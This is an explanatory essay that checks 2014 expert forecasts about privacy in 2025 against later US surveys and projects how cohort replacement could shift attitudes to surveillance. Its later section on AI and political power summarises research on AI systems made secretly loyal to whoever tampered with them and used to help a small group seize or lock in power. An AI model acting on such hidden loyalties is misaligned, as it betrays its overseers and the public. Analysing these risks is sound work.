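California passed the first comprehensive state consumer privacy law in the US in 2018, and 20 states had one by the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025). Late that year, Francis and Stauss wrote in *Retrospective* (2025) that it might be the first year since 2020 in which no state passed a new one. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) then listed four new laws, in Louisiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and Vermont, which take effect between January 2027 and January 2028.

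Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, though 24 states had one by June 2026, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). That month, House Republicans held a hearing on a national standard, which its supporters presented as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace the state laws. Critics said it would weaken protections in states such as California, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September.

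The 55% who said no were right about the United States. Fewer than half of the states had a law in 2025, and most Americans still worried about how companies used their data and understood little about it. However, the 2014 question did not name a country, and respondents thinking of Europe could point to the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the European Union since 2018.

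As a group, the experts did only slightly better than a coin toss by Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Treating the 45% of experts who said yes as a 45% forecast gives the group a score of 0.45², or about 0.20, because the event did not happen.

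Alex Halavais, a social scientist at Arizona State University, expected several privacy systems in smaller communities and none with broad acceptance, which is close to what happened. Bud Levin, a psychologist and futurist, expected privacy laws to become so incompatible with normal behavior that they would breed contempt for government. In YouGov's June 2026 survey, 77% of adult citizens supported a "digital privacy bill of rights" and 7% opposed it.

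The state laws mostly govern companies and do little to limit police cameras, so the spread of these laws is evidence only about tolerance of commercial monitoring.

### How the predictions about norms turned out

The table compares some of the predictions with later surveys:

| Prediction for 2025 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about privacy will decrease as more people grow up online (Grudin) | Adults "very" concerned about consumer privacy rose from 44% in 2022 to 51% in 2026, according to CivicScience | Wrong |
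| Practices that shock people in 2014 will be commonplace and won't bother them much (Stewart Baker, lawyer) | 59% consider the collection of Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion | Right that they would be common, wrong that few would mind |
| People will want more privacy but give up more control (Kochan) | Concern and resignation both rose | Right |
| Most users will take some steps to limit the collection of their data (Bill Woodcock, internet engineer) | 55% have used at least one privacy tool, such as a private browser window | Right, narrowly |

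Nearly a fifth of adults in 2025 were children in 2014, so the generational replacement Grudin described did take place, but it did not make the country less concerned.

The director of a civil liberties group predicted that by 2025 people would get used to mass surveillance and no longer expect privacy. People did stop expecting privacy in the sense of predicting it, but most still thought they were entitled to some. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 57% thought the government was currently using facial recognition on citizens in public, and 32% thought this included them. Only 9% said such monitoring was always acceptable.

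How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the year it is checked. In mid-2025, Americans were more willing to trade privacy for safety than in 2017, and a majority supported police license plate readers, so forecasts of growing tolerance could have seemed correct. A year later, both willingness and support had fallen sharply. A temporary shift in opinion can make a forecast for a single year turn out right, so a fair test needs several years of data.

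### What cohort replacement alone would do

In 2026, 30% of Americans under 30 told YouGov that it was never acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's face in public using facial recognition, compared with 20% of those 65 and over and 26% of all adults. Suppose that over the next two decades the oldest fifth of adults die and people who answer like today's youngest group replace them. Then:

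change in the total = share replaced × (newcomers' figure − figure of those replaced)

= 0.20 × (30 − 20) = 2 percentage points

The total would rise from 26% to 28% by 2046 if nobody changed their mind, future young adults answered like today's, everyone who died came from the oldest group, and immigrants answered like everyone else. YouGov's margin of error for its whole sample is four points, so a single repeat of the survey in 2046 could easily miss the change.

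Aging could cancel the effect of generational change. If today's adults became only three percentage points less likely to object over 20 years, the share of adults who object would stay at about 26%, because today's adults will make up roughly 70% of the adult population in 2046.

The Cato Institute's 2023 question about government cameras in every home gives a larger change in the other direction. The table assumes that each cohort keeps its view and that newcomers match the under-30s of 2023. The population shares are rough estimates:

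| Group | In favor | Share of adults in 2023 | Share of adults in 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet adults in 2023 | 29% (assumed) | 0% | 30% |
| Under 30 in 2023 | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| 30 to 44 in 2023 | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| 45 and over in 2023 | 6% | 55% | 28% |
| Total in favor | | 14% | 20% |

By the early 2040s, about a fifth of adults would favor the cameras. No one in this calculation becomes more tolerant. Support rises only because people who were over 45 at the start, who oppose the cameras almost unanimously, shrink from over half of adults to little more than a quarter.

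Cato's figures would fit equally well if tolerance declined with age. In that case, someone who was 29 in 2023 would answer like the over-45s by 2043, each new group of young adults would start at 29%, and the total would stay at about 14%. If half the gap between age groups came from age and half from birth year, the total would rise to about 17%.

Errors in the survey could affect the forecast as much as the choice between age and cohort explanations. Careless answers may have inflated support among the young, and a rough correction put their true figure at about 14%. If support were 14% among everyone under 45, the same projection would show overall support rising from about 10% to 12%.

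The two projections also differ on whether tolerance is growing. Generational replacement adds people who object to facial recognition, but it also adds people who approve of home cameras. Forecasters can therefore find a survey question to support the claim that each generation will accept more surveillance or the claim that each will accept less.

Both changes are small compared with recent shifts in opinion. Judging by the figures Slashdot quotes, support for license plate readers fell by at least 12 points in one year, twice the 20-year change for home cameras and six times the change for facial recognition. Replacement could still matter more in the long run, because swings in opinion often reverse while replacement tends to keep moving opinion in the same direction, as Davis found for free speech. But this requires a lasting difference between cohorts, and the evidence for one in attitudes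 to state monitoring is weak.

### Surveillance as protection against catastrophe

Some long-term forecasts depend less on whether people like surveillance than on whether governments come to need it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known argument of this kind. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials.

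In such a world, a tiny minority could do enormous harm. If all eight billion people had the means and one in a million wanted to use them, there would be 8,000 attackers, and the police would have to stop nearly all of them in advance. Bostrom therefore considers an extreme form of preventive policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious activity.

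He does not claim that the world is certainly vulnerable in this way, and he warns that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power. He also discusses alternatives, such as restricting dangerous technologies.

Public consent could help introduce such a system, but the system would have to be compulsory to work. If wearing the device were voluntary and 1% of people refused, 80 of the 8,000 attackers would go unwatched even if refusers were no more dangerous than anyone else. In practice, attackers would be the most eager to refuse. No form of monitoring comes close to the level of agreement a voluntary system would need. In the National Policing Institute's survey, even the most popular use, finding missing children with license plate readers, was acceptable to only 88.3% of Americans.

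A catastrophe could persuade a majority to accept laws requiring monitoring devices. Their acceptance might not last, since support for monitoring phones and e-mail began to fade within months of September 11, but the laws and the devices could remain.

### Governments that never fall

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what could keep a totalitarian government in power for a thousand years. He argues that the main weakness of past regimes was succession, not popular revolt. After Stalin and Mao died, leaders with less faith in the system relaxed it, and the example of richer and freer countries encouraged further change.

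A world government would have no freer neighbors, and medicine that greatly extended a dictator's life would delay the succession. Better surveillance could help a regime find dissidents, including doubters among its own future leaders. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. This is his personal judgment, based on a small number of regimes.

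This forecast could come true without public approval. Such a regime needs people to obey and to believe that resistance is hopeless. Lasting political disengagement in heavily watched East German counties suggests that surveillance can also weaken people's will to resist.

Norms can recover once a regime falls, as support for free speech did among eastern Germans born after 1989. But those people grew up in a reunified democracy, so their views aren't evidence of what would happen under a regime that lasted for generations.

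### AI and the lock-in of political power

The Stasi depended on its informers, and any of them could shirk, lie or refuse. Software that interprets recordings makes surveillance much less dependent on people. Recent work on AI and political power extends the argument to soldiers and officials.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a small group could seize power without their cooperation. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to someone who had tampered with them. A few people might also have sole access to the most capable systems.

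In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI systems could preserve an institution's goals for an extremely long time, because people can copy software exactly and it does not age. If so, a regime could avoid the succession problem that Caplan describes. Both arguments assume AI systems that reliably do what their controllers intend, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

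*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of public control without a coup. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labor. As AI supplies more of the labor and tax revenue, governments have less reason to respond to citizens, even if elections continue.

A coup carried out with AI would not need public consent if the public could not stop it. Gradual disempowerment would happen through many separate decisions, such as a new benefits system or a police contract, and the public could object to each one. It would not need public approval, because resignation would be enough. For this forecast, the 74% of American internet users who were resigned to losing control of their data in 2022 are more worrying than the few who favor home cameras.

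Tolerance still matters while people have the power to refuse. Residents may accept a camera network because it finds missing children, but a later government could use the same network against its opponents. Singapore's contact tracing data also changed purpose, on a much smaller scale.

Surveillance does not guarantee control. The threat of facial recognition did not stop the Budapest Pride march in 2025. East Germany was one of the most closely watched societies in history, yet its government gave way to mass protests in 1989, once it could no longer count on Soviet troops. A future government whose police and soldiers were machines might not be limited by the need for human forces.

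### What would change a forecast

The most useful evidence about tolerance would come from asking identical questions over many years and publishing the answers by birth year. Reliably detecting a five-point change in a cohort would take about 1,300 people from that cohort in each survey. YouGov's 2026 sample had only 271 people under 30, but the August 2026 poll on license plate readers, with 20,000 respondents, would have been large enough.

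| Evidence | Would support a forecast of growing tolerance | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The facial recognition question, repeated in 2036 | Fewer than 30% of the new under-30s say "never acceptable" | The new under-30s object as much as those of 2026, or more |
| A panel that follows people who were under 30 in 2026 | They object less as they get older, even in years without a terrorist attack or scandal | They keep their view, or object more |
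| Places with long exposure, such as British towns with cameras since the 1990s | Support rises after installation and rises less in similar towns without cameras | Support stays flat or falls, as it did in most areas that Gill and Spriggs studied |
| An easy way to refuse, such as a vote on renewing a camera contract | Few people use it | Many use it after years of silence |

The pattern across rows matters more than any single result. For example, if panel members objected less as they aged but new young adults kept starting at 30%, the national figure would stay flat. If both groups objected less each year, the likely cause would be events or a general change in norms, and the trend could reverse.

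Forecasts of lasting political control need indicators other than public tolerance, because people can lose the power to remove cameras without becoming more tolerant of them. The most relevant are whether officials can still refuse an order to search the records, whether judges must approve searches, how soon the records expire, and who can end the program. A town that can cancel its contract by a council vote would lose that power if a national agency took over the cameras, whatever its residents thought of them.
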